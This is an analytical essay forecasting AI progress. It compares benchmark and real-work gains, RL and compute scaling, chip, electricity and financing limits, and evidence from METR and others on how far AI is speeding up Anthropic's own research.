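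When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In the July 2026 update, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the two leading models, but he was reporting the index's own results.

This rise is hard to compare with OpenAI's because the two started from such different levels. AI gained less on freelance projects in percentage points, but more in the odds of success, the measure used in METR's curve.

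| Measure | Period | Success rate | Rise in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects | October 2025 to July 2026 | 2.5% to 16.1% | 7.5-fold |
| OpenAI tasks of 2–4 hours | March to October 2026 | 23% to 46% | 2.9-fold |
| OpenAI tasks of 4–8 hours | March to October 2026 | 13% to 35% | 3.6-fold |

Even allowing for the two extra months, the odds rose faster on the freelance projects. This is the best evidence against the idea that progress is confined to work a program can grade, since nobody can write a test for whether a client will like an animation. But the index partly overlaps with programming, because web applications are software and an agent can produce a 3D model or a chart by writing code. The July score also depends on one model, and Opus 4.8 scored only half as high, at 8.3%. Agents failed at five out of six projects, so a client would still have needed freelancers.

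### A constant lag or a widening gap

On a logarithmic chart with one line for benchmarks and a lower one for ordinary work, there are two ways to measure how far work is behind. The vertical distance between the lines is the gap, a ratio such as Naam's 33. The horizontal distance is the lag, the time ordinary work needs to reach the level that benchmarks show today. If both lines double every d months and the gap is r, then

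lag = d × log₂ r.

Naam's rule and Epoch AI's pace of 14 points a year imply a doubling time of 4.3 months. At that rate, a 33-fold gap is a lag of about 22 months, so a ratio that seems alarming can be a fairly short delay.

As long as the doubling time stays the same, a constant gap is equivalent to a constant lag. When progress speeds up, the same lag produces a larger gap. With a lag of 20 months, the gap is 32-fold if benchmark performance doubles every four months and over 1,000-fold if it doubles every two. A growing ratio may therefore mean only that benchmark progress has sped up and ordinary work has yet to follow, so it doesn't prove that ordinary work has been left behind.

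The lag grows if AI improves more slowly on ordinary work. Suppose the length of tasks AI can complete starts at 8 hours on benchmarks and doubles every four months, while on ordinary work it starts at 15 minutes.

| Months | Benchmarks | Work with a constant lag | Work doubling every eight months | Lag in the slower case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 20 months |
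| 12 | 64 hours | 2 hours | 42 minutes | 26 months |
| 24 | 512 hours | 16 hours | 2 hours | 32 months |

In OpenAI's data, the 50% time horizon was 51 minutes in March 2026, about what the best models in METR's tests reached in January 2025, 14 months earlier. The October figure of 2 hours 13 minutes matches METR's results for August 2025, again 14 months earlier, or for about May 2025 on METR's newer set of tasks. The lag therefore stayed roughly constant or grew by a couple of months, although the difference between the time horizons themselves became much larger. At the 80% time horizon, Naam's evidence suggests that the lag is growing.

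People who expect a break with history need the lag between checkable tasks and ordinary work to stay constant or shrink. If it does, the 2026 leap in coding and mathematics should show up in ordinary computer work in 2027 and 2028. Patel allows for ordinary work to fall behind for a while, because he expects automated research to produce models that can catch up.

Marcus and others who expect a plateau should predict a widening gap between checkable tasks and ordinary work, since they think most of the recent gains depend on a program that can check the answer. Slow growth at 80% fits that prediction, but the sixfold rise on freelance projects does not.

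A constant lag in what AI can do is consistent with the view that AI follows a steady trend with slow effects, because a delay of one or two years is short compared with the decades Narayanan expects adoption to take. People who hold this view should also expect the lag to differ between occupations, as it already does between kinds of work at OpenAI.

These expectations will differ by April 2027. METR's best estimate of the time horizon reached 12 hours in February 2026, so if the lag stays at 14 months, OpenAI's agents should have a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on the company's own tasks that month. If their time horizon on those tasks instead keeps doubling every five months, it will be about five hours. They would then succeed on around 48% of tasks of four to eight hours, compared with 62% under a constant lag.

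## Whether compute, data and money can keep growing

Forecasts for 2027 and beyond assume that AI companies can keep increasing the inputs that have improved their models so far. The main input is computing power, or compute, which companies use for pretraining, reinforcement learning, and running finished models. Better algorithms and data get more out of the same compute. Several of these inputs have been growing faster than the industries that supply them.

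### What has driven the gains

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Progress in algorithms and data, together called software progress, is harder to measure. Researchers measure it by estimating how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same level of ability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is ten times less, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50.

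The two effects multiply. Five times as much compute, used ten times as efficiently, is equivalent to 50 times as much compute with the old methods. On a logarithmic scale, software contributes 59% of that yearly growth. At the two ends of Ho's range it contributes 30% or 71%, so it isn't clear whether software or compute matters more. Ho's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that compute contributed more over an earlier decade.

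A tenfold gain in efficiency each year also seems too fast to come from algorithms alone. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a million-fold gain between two fairly similar designs. Ho thinks most of the gain came from better data. Companies have moved from raw web pages to filtered and artificial text, and they pay experts to write training material. One supplier, Surge AI, has passed $1 billion in revenue.

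Another part of software progress may depend on growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) broke down an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency and traced most of it to inventions that save more as training runs get bigger. In small experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design to reach the same result, and in experiments 30 times larger it needed 26 times less. Inventions that help equally at every size together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, according to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The researchers extrapolated from experiments about 100,000 times smaller than a modern training run, so the exact split is doubtful. But if they are broadly right, slower growth in compute would also slow software progress.

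Data is limited mostly by price. People write new text far more slowly than companies add chips, so better data has to come from paid experts or from other models. Training on a stronger model's output takes very little compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the original training compute. But this method requires a stronger model to learn from, so it helps trailing developers more than leading ones.

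### Why RL could grow so quickly, and only once

The case for a temporary jump starts from how little RL companies did at first. Suppose a company's training compute grows fourfold a year, and that over two years it raises RL's share of the total from 1% to 50%:

| Year | Total compute | RL share | RL compute | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 1 | 99 |
| 1 | 400 | 7% | 28 | 372 |
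| 2 | 1,600 | 50% | 800 | 800 |
| 3 | 6,400 | 50% | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 25,600 | 50% | 12,800 | 12,800 |

RL compute grows 28-fold a year for two years and then only fourfold. Test scores tend to rise by a similar amount for each tenfold increase in compute, at least in the middle of their range. RL compute growth slows from 1.45 tenfold increases a year to 0.6, so RL's contribution to progress falls by nearly three fifths, even though the method still works and the budget is still growing. Pretraining makes up for some of this. Its compute only about doubles in year 2, while RL is taking over the budget, but grows fourfold again in year 3.

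RL also takes a lot of compute to improve a model, which matters once it is no longer a small part of training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much compute per question raised the model's score on the AIME mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much RL. This fits the training curves for o1 and its successor o3, in which a 10,000-fold increase in RL raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

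Each GPT model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. More speculatively, Ord estimates that an equal jump through reinforcement learning (RL) alone would take a million times more RL compute. He thought that by November 2025 companies had already increased RL compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the cost of training. A second million-fold increase would multiply the total training cost by about a million.

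Scaling RL becomes much more expensive once it uses as much compute as pretraining. Before then, a tenfold increase in RL might raise the total training cost by a tenth, but at that point it raises the cost 5.5-fold. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this level in July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were probably close. He thought there might be "another jump or two" beyond GPT-5 before RL became expensive to scale.

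*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports RL experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, and fits S-curves to the results. A score that cannot exceed 100% has to level off somewhere, so the shape alone doesn't mean that gains from RL are running out, although it seems to support Ord.

The blog forecast of a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 was based on the same catch-up argument. After two years of progress at double the old rate, time horizons would be about ten times as long as on the old trend, which puts them roughly two years ahead. Progress would then return to the old rate and the lead would stop growing, so the forecast describes a level shift.

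Neither METR's November chart nor the ECI shows the slowdown yet, but the forecast covers another year. Ord's "jump or two" has arguably happened, since the best time horizon has grown more than tenfold since GPT-5. RL may have slowed as forecast while something else took its place, but outsiders can't check because companies rarely publish how they divide their compute.

### What long tasks cost

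If more RL is too expensive, companies can let models think for longer. They pay for training once, but they pay for thinking time on every task. In December 2025, Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked whether METR's chart was rising partly because each new model spent more. He took the cost of a task and divided it by the hours a person would need for it. These are his readings of METR's data:

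| Worker | Task | Cost per human hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | Any length | $120 |
| Grok 4 | At its cheapest | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Near its limit | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours, its limit | $350 |

An agent can be very cheap on tasks well within its ability but cost more than a person on tasks at the edge of its ability, where it also fails half the time. Ord found that models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour. If that continued, the METR trend would show when agents become able to do longer tasks, some time before using them for those tasks is worth the money.

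He called this moderate evidence. It came from a handful of models, he had not plotted cost against release date, and METR's prices for OpenAI's models were partly guesses that may have been several times too high. The same data count against his comparison of RL with thinking time. Each model's curve flattens as spending rises, so on a long enough task no amount of extra thinking lets a weak model match a better-trained one. On those tasks, RL may be worth much more than one would infer from the exam scores.

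Events since then only partly support Ord's worry. Claude Mythos Preview was far more expensive to use than its predecessor. By the end of the summer, the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers were spending as much on agents each day as seven engineers would cost at $120 an hour. But that is total spending, and it may be buying far more work than seven engineers would do.

Many other users don't see the cost of thinking time because they pay for a subscription. Zvi quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that Anthropic's $200-a-month plan allows $11,726 worth of Claude Opus 5.5 at list prices, but only $2,460 worth of the stronger Fable 5.2. Because thinking time is expensive, the best performance will probably cost more, as it already does in 2026, and become affordable only after a delay.

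### Pretraining after the stall

Perplexity figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that its pretraining has recovered from the stall. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the figures as logarithms, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce major mathematical results at about 0.76.

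If these are natural logarithms, perplexity was 2.7 for GPT-3.5, 2.5 for GPT-4 and 2.1 for the later model. These values are low partly because the test material is OpenAI's own code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose. Perplexity fell nearly twice as much from GPT-4 to the later model as it did from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

The stall was at least partly a choice. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on RL and other post-training for a smaller model. The same happens to pretraining in year 2 of the RL example. Pachocki credits the 2026 improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work.

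These figures contradict the claim that pretraining is exhausted, at least at OpenAI. According to Zvi, Microsoft has also reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on the same test, and the score is comparable with OpenAI's because both companies divide text into pieces in the same way. So a second company has got well past GPT-4's level. But one score doesn't show a trend, and both companies could be improving faster at code than at everything else.

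Nobody knows how much further the score can fall. Some text is unpredictable, so the score has a floor above zero. If the floor is 0.6, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 was about half of the possible improvement. If it is 0.3, the drop was a quarter. Pachocki expects progress on this measure to slow near the floor, but thinks small gains there will bring larger leaps in ability. He expects new capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, so he does not expect progress to end soon.

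### The supply of chips

Pretraining and RL can keep growing only if manufacturers make enough chips. Epoch AI's growth rates show that the leading AI companies are growing faster than their suppliers. Hyperscalers, the giant cloud and internet companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, build most of the data centres.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | 5-fold |
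| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |
| Compute in newly sold AI chips | 2.5-fold |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending | 1.7-fold |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.5-fold |

The last two rows multiply to about 2.5, so they roughly account for the growth in newly sold compute. The leading companies can increase their compute faster than that only by taking a larger share of the total, and they still have room. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five.

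As with RL, the leaders' share of chips can rise quickly only until it is large. On this arithmetic, their compute could grow no faster than the supply of chips from around 2030, or sooner if other AI companies expand as fast. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the world would have to multiply its spending on AI infrastructure by about 2.7 every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of what the world now produces in a year. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

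Progress will probably slow as a result. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, and software kept improving tenfold a year, METR's doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 4.4. If software progress slowed in proportion to compute, the doubling time would lengthen to 6.3 months, close to the original seven. Both estimates assume that time horizons depend on compute and software in the way described above. Other factors also affect the pace, since METR found that compute had not caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

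### Electricity and memory

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that they will use 1,000 in 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. Delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are holding construction back, according to Asianet Newsable's report on the projection. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and developers will not build them all.

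AI's part of that increase would equal about 44 gigawatts of continuous power. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025 and expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. The chipmaker Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for several AI companies by the end of 2028. A few customers would therefore need much of the IEA's five-year increase within three years, so either the projection is too low or some of these plans will run late.

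Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so sites already under construction will provide most of the new capacity until late 2028. Limited electricity supply therefore looks likely to slow growth from about 2028, and to cause delays before then in crowded places. Growth need not stop, because existing data centres would keep running and newer chips do more work with the same power.

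Memory is already scarce. AI chips need a fast kind called high-bandwidth memory. It accounts for 63% of their component costs, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The market researcher IDC found that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of available memory capacity, Android Authority reported in December. IDC expects phone and computer sales to fall in 2026 and again in 2027 as a result.

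AI companies already buy half of the memory supply, so outbidding everyone else could at most double their share. Further growth would have to wait for new factories. So far, limited supply has raised prices, which AI companies have been willing to pay. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents at once.

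### Borrowed money

In April 2026, hyperscalers expected to invest almost $700 billion over the year, still too little to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). By June, their capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors.

Lenders have so far been willing to fund AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion of this to buy Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stopped paying, and most of the $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion pays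 8.5% because it has no such promise and is repaid last. Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

These guarantees move the risk to Broadcom and Google without removing it, and everyone involved is relying on Anthropic's revenue to keep growing. Revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November, as reported by Fortune. But quarter-on-quarter growth had slowed from about 144% to about 47%. The company made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit in the second quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for compute. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares.

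The operating loss is about 3% of revenue, which is small for a company growing this fast. The $895 billion of future spending commitments in the same filing is a bigger worry, because it equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If revenue grew by 47% a year, instead of 47% a quarter, cumulative revenue would pass $895 billion in the fifth year, though some of that would have to pay for staff and other costs. Anthropic could therefore meet its commitments if its growth slowed sharply, but not if it stopped growing.

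Marcus's scenario, in which investors lose patience before the technology reaches a limit, could thus happen at almost any time from 2027, but it would probably not stop progress at once. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If spending had then stayed flat, better chips alone would have let the stock double in the next year and grow by about 75% in the year after. A crash that cut spending would slow this growth more, and a heavily indebted company might have to stop training new models.

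### Slowing down on purpose

Governments or companies could also deliberately limit progress while chips, power and money were still plentiful. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures partly to propose such a limit. Companies would agree not to train beyond a certain score until they could monitor their models well enough, and would then set the next limit.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a new generation normally takes six months, a 90-day wait would cut the pace by at most a third. The cut would be smaller if people and older models kept working on the next generation during the wait.

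Neither proposal was in force in early December, and the companies' plans may not match what they call for. As Zvi points out, Anthropic says in its filing that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

An agreed limit could look just like a technical plateau on a chart of test results. The inputs would differ, because companies could keep buying chips and improving their algorithms while the limit was in place. When it was lifted, they could use several years' worth of both at once, and test results might jump.

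## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If chips, electricity and money become harder to get towards the end of the decade, progress will slow unless software improves faster. AI models might speed up that improvement by doing AI research, and a lasting break with history depends on this more than on anything else. The gains from a new training method run out, but the help from AI models keeps growing if each one helps to build a better one. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months.

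### How a loop can speed up or fade

Better AI makes research faster, but improvements also get harder to find because researchers make the easy ones first. Progress speeds up by itself only if the first effect outweighs the second.

Suppose we measure AI ability by the efficiency of the software, so that ability doubles when a given result takes half as much compute. Each doubling makes research s times faster, and the next doubling takes h times as much research as the last. Then

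next doubling time = last doubling time × h/s.

Each doubling comes sooner than the one before if s is greater than h, and later if s is smaller. In the table below, the number of staff and chips stays fixed, the first doubling takes 12 months, and h is 1.5.

| Doubling | No help from AI, s = 1 (months) | Some help, s = 1.25 (months) | More help, s = 1.6 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
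| 2 | 18.0 | 14.4 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 27.0 | 17.3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 40.5 | 20.7 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 60.8 | 24.9 | 9.3 |

With s at 1.25, AI has made research more than twice as fast by the fifth doubling, but progress still slows down. Evidence that AI speeds up research is therefore not enough to show that the feedback loop is self-sustaining. With s at 1.6, each doubling takes about 6% less time than the one before, and the total time never exceeds 16 years, however many doublings there are.

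A loop can also run into work that AI can't speed up. If that is a fifth of the work, the whole can go at most five times faster, because that fifth takes as long as it always did. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. If f is the share that stays slow and AI does the rest x times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1/(f + (1 − f)/x).

If a fifth of the work stays at its current speed, doing the rest ten times faster makes the whole 3.6 times faster, and doing it a hundred times faster makes the whole 4.8 times faster. In AI research, the slow part might be waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. But this calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. A company with plenty of research labour and few chips could plan its experiments more carefully and run smaller ones, so the real limit on the overall speed-up may be higher. The limit would also rise if AI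 learned to do the slow part.

### METR's study of Anthropic

AI companies have supplied most of the public information about their technology, as KSL notes in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, gave an outside view. METR's staff worked on it for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October.

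According to the summary that Zvi quotes, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and on the efficiency of pretraining and RL, staff numbers, and records of code and of spending on agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they did not try the unreleased models.

On the main measure, the AECI, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years. The data include unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

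The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Brinsa adds that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration.

METR also made a broader judgement using non-public evidence. Most of the team thought that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

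The team was confident that training compute had not caused the acceleration, because its growth had not sped up. Compute kept growing throughout, though, so it could still account for much of Anthropic's progress.

METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI as of October 2026. If Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old pace without AI's growing contribution, so the extra help from AI raised the pace by about two thirds. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of them.

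AI mostly worked as an assistant. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Similarly, OpenAI's records show that agents working alone still failed at more than half of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Any feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development still depends on people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

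METR had expected a large acceleration to be hard because returns diminish and progress relies on growing compute. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it was not confident in the conclusion.

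### How far the study can be trusted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders cannot check the 80% estimate, on which the case for a feedback loop depends heavily. Even the researchers at both organisations who had seen the evidence were unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

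The AECI covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate progress in research that depends on judgement. The comparison period may also have been slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 30% higher than METR's baseline, the factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.5.

The estimate could also be too low. METR noted that some growth rates had recently risen again, and that the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

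Anthropic's own published estimates had been lower. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. One of the company's indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The errors in these estimates are too large for anyone to date when the speed-up crosses a threshold of exactly two.

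### Trials with and without AI

METR's study estimates the effect of AI from a company's overall pace. A randomised trial measures this effect directly by randomly assigning who may use AI on which task.

METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down, ran from February to June 2025. The developers were experienced and worked on their own open-source projects, which they knew well.

In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use.

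| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of them, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither later result alone rules out that AI had no effect. METR thinks the real benefit was larger than measured, because developers kept the tasks where AI would help most out of the trial. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back certain tasks. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

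A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it helps with most. For example, a developer might have nine tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.5 with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI would cut the total time for all ten from 65 hours to 42.5, a saving of 35%. If the developer held back the tenth task, the trial would show a saving of only 10%.

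METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble judging how long each task took. METR concluded that AI was probably helping these developers more than in early 2025, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much. The trials don't support the claim that programmers in general were working twice as fast by the end of 2025, though because of the missing tasks, they don't rule out a speedup that large for the keenest users.

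METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that avoided the refusals by giving every participant AI. It randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Each had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model, so the task is a small but real piece of AI research.

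People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. That is a large gain for models released four months apart. But this was a pilot with a single task, and a computer can grade the result by timing the script. Hours saved can also exaggerate the benefit. If the last few hours with Opus 4.6 bring only tiny improvements, a group using Fable 5 can match that result hours earlier and still finish with a script that is only slightly faster.

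Speed is also a poor guide if a newer model costs much more to run. Tom Cunningham's July 2026 essay *Metrics of Agent Ability*, listed in METR's *Notes*, surveys ways to compare agents with people at different levels of spending. Suppose an agent with a budget of $50 speeds up a script more than a person would for the same money, but a person with $5,000 finds a redesign that the agent would miss at any price. The person overtakes the agent at some budget in between, which we could call an expenditure horizon, by analogy with the time horizon. If this horizon rose from one model to the next, agents would be taking over larger pieces of research as well as doing small ones faster.

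### Why a faster worker doesn't make an equally fast company

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, The Indian Express reports. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers. Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, the company could be improving its models only twice as fast.

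This is partly because people use AI for work they would never have done by hand. In a May survey, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed (how long tasks take) and value (what a worker's team or managers would find worthwhile).

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week on the same kind of work as before AI, at twice the old speed. They spend the other half on extras, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, at 20 times the old speed. Doing all of this by hand would take 40 + 400 = 440 hours, so the researcher can truthfully report working 11 times as fast. But if an hour of hand work on the extras is worth only 5% as much as an hour of ordinary work, those 400 hours are worth 20 hours of ordinary work. The researcher has then produced 60 hours' worth of value instead of 40, a real gain of 1.5 times.

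When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it reported that its staff estimated the model made them about four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that this claim could mean several things. He prefers to measure how much faster employees would have to work without any AI for the company to be as well off as it is with AI, which he calls serial labour acceleration. Having four times as many employees would help much less than having the same employees work four times as fast, because many steps in research have to wait for earlier ones.

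His formula for the speed of research on algorithms is

R = L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is how many times faster the staff work and C is how many times more compute they have for experiments. If both quadruple, research goes four times as fast. If only the staff speed up, it goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast, because they have no more chips to try their ideas on.

Greenblatt then attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. Overall progress therefore speeds up by

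P = (2/3) × R + 1/3.

For a fourfold gain, P is about 1.75. The first row below gives the result of his formula for his estimate for April, and the last row gives the result for the October poll.

| Staff faster by a factor of | Algorithm research faster by | AI progress faster by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 1.75 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also finds 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, and with those values, a 12-fold gain for staff would speed up progress by a factor of between 1.7 and 4.1. His formula also has no hard bottleneck, and he doesn't rely on it for gains of more than about 30-fold.

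In April, he thought a true fourfold gain was very unlikely. It would have cut his median estimate of the time until an automated coder from four years to about 1.3. His own estimate of the gain was a factor of 1.55. *My picture of the present in AI*, published shortly before the Mythos announcement, gave a similar figure of about 1.6 for the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

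METR's later attribution implies a much larger effect. By Greenblatt's formula, staff would have to work about 3.5 times as fast for AI to raise the pace of progress by two thirds. This figure and the earlier 1.55 rest on rough judgements by different people, and METR's covers only the extra help since the earlier period, so they don't support a trend. A rise from 1.55 to 3.5 in half a year would be strong evidence for a feedback loop if both figures were measurements of the same thing.

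### What eight times as much code is worth

Code output is another way to estimate the effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the true gain in researchers' output, assuming that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding (Kwa 2026). In a standard economic model, an eightfold increase in code then multiplies their overall output by √8, or about 2.8. The estimate barely changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other.

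The eightfold rise in code also counts against one kind of bottleneck, in which coding and the rest of research must grow in fixed proportion. If coding took no time, researchers could spend all their time on the rest, but that would at most double it, so they could use at most twice as much code. They produced eight times as much, so either the bottleneck is less strict or much of the code is of little use.

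Some of the eightfold rise in lines of code probably reflects longer code rather than more work. Developers in METR's first trial wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Using a middle value from that range, Kwa reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold and the gain for researchers to about twofold. METR also found in March that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

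Kwa estimates that coding agents alone give Anthropic's researchers a gain of about 2.5, and notes that others at METR disagree. Under Greenblatt's formula, that gain speeds up AI progress by a factor of about 1.4. This speedup is well below METR's estimate for October, but the 2.5 figure is from the spring, before the latest internal models, and leaves out any help with reading, planning or analysis.

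### A one-time gain or a loop

A sceptic can accept that AI made Anthropic's research faster and still expect progress to slow down again, because automating a given share of the work brings a one-time gain. Agents have taken over most of the coding. Once coding takes researchers almost no time, better agents can't save them much more time on it, and chips and good judgement become the bottleneck.

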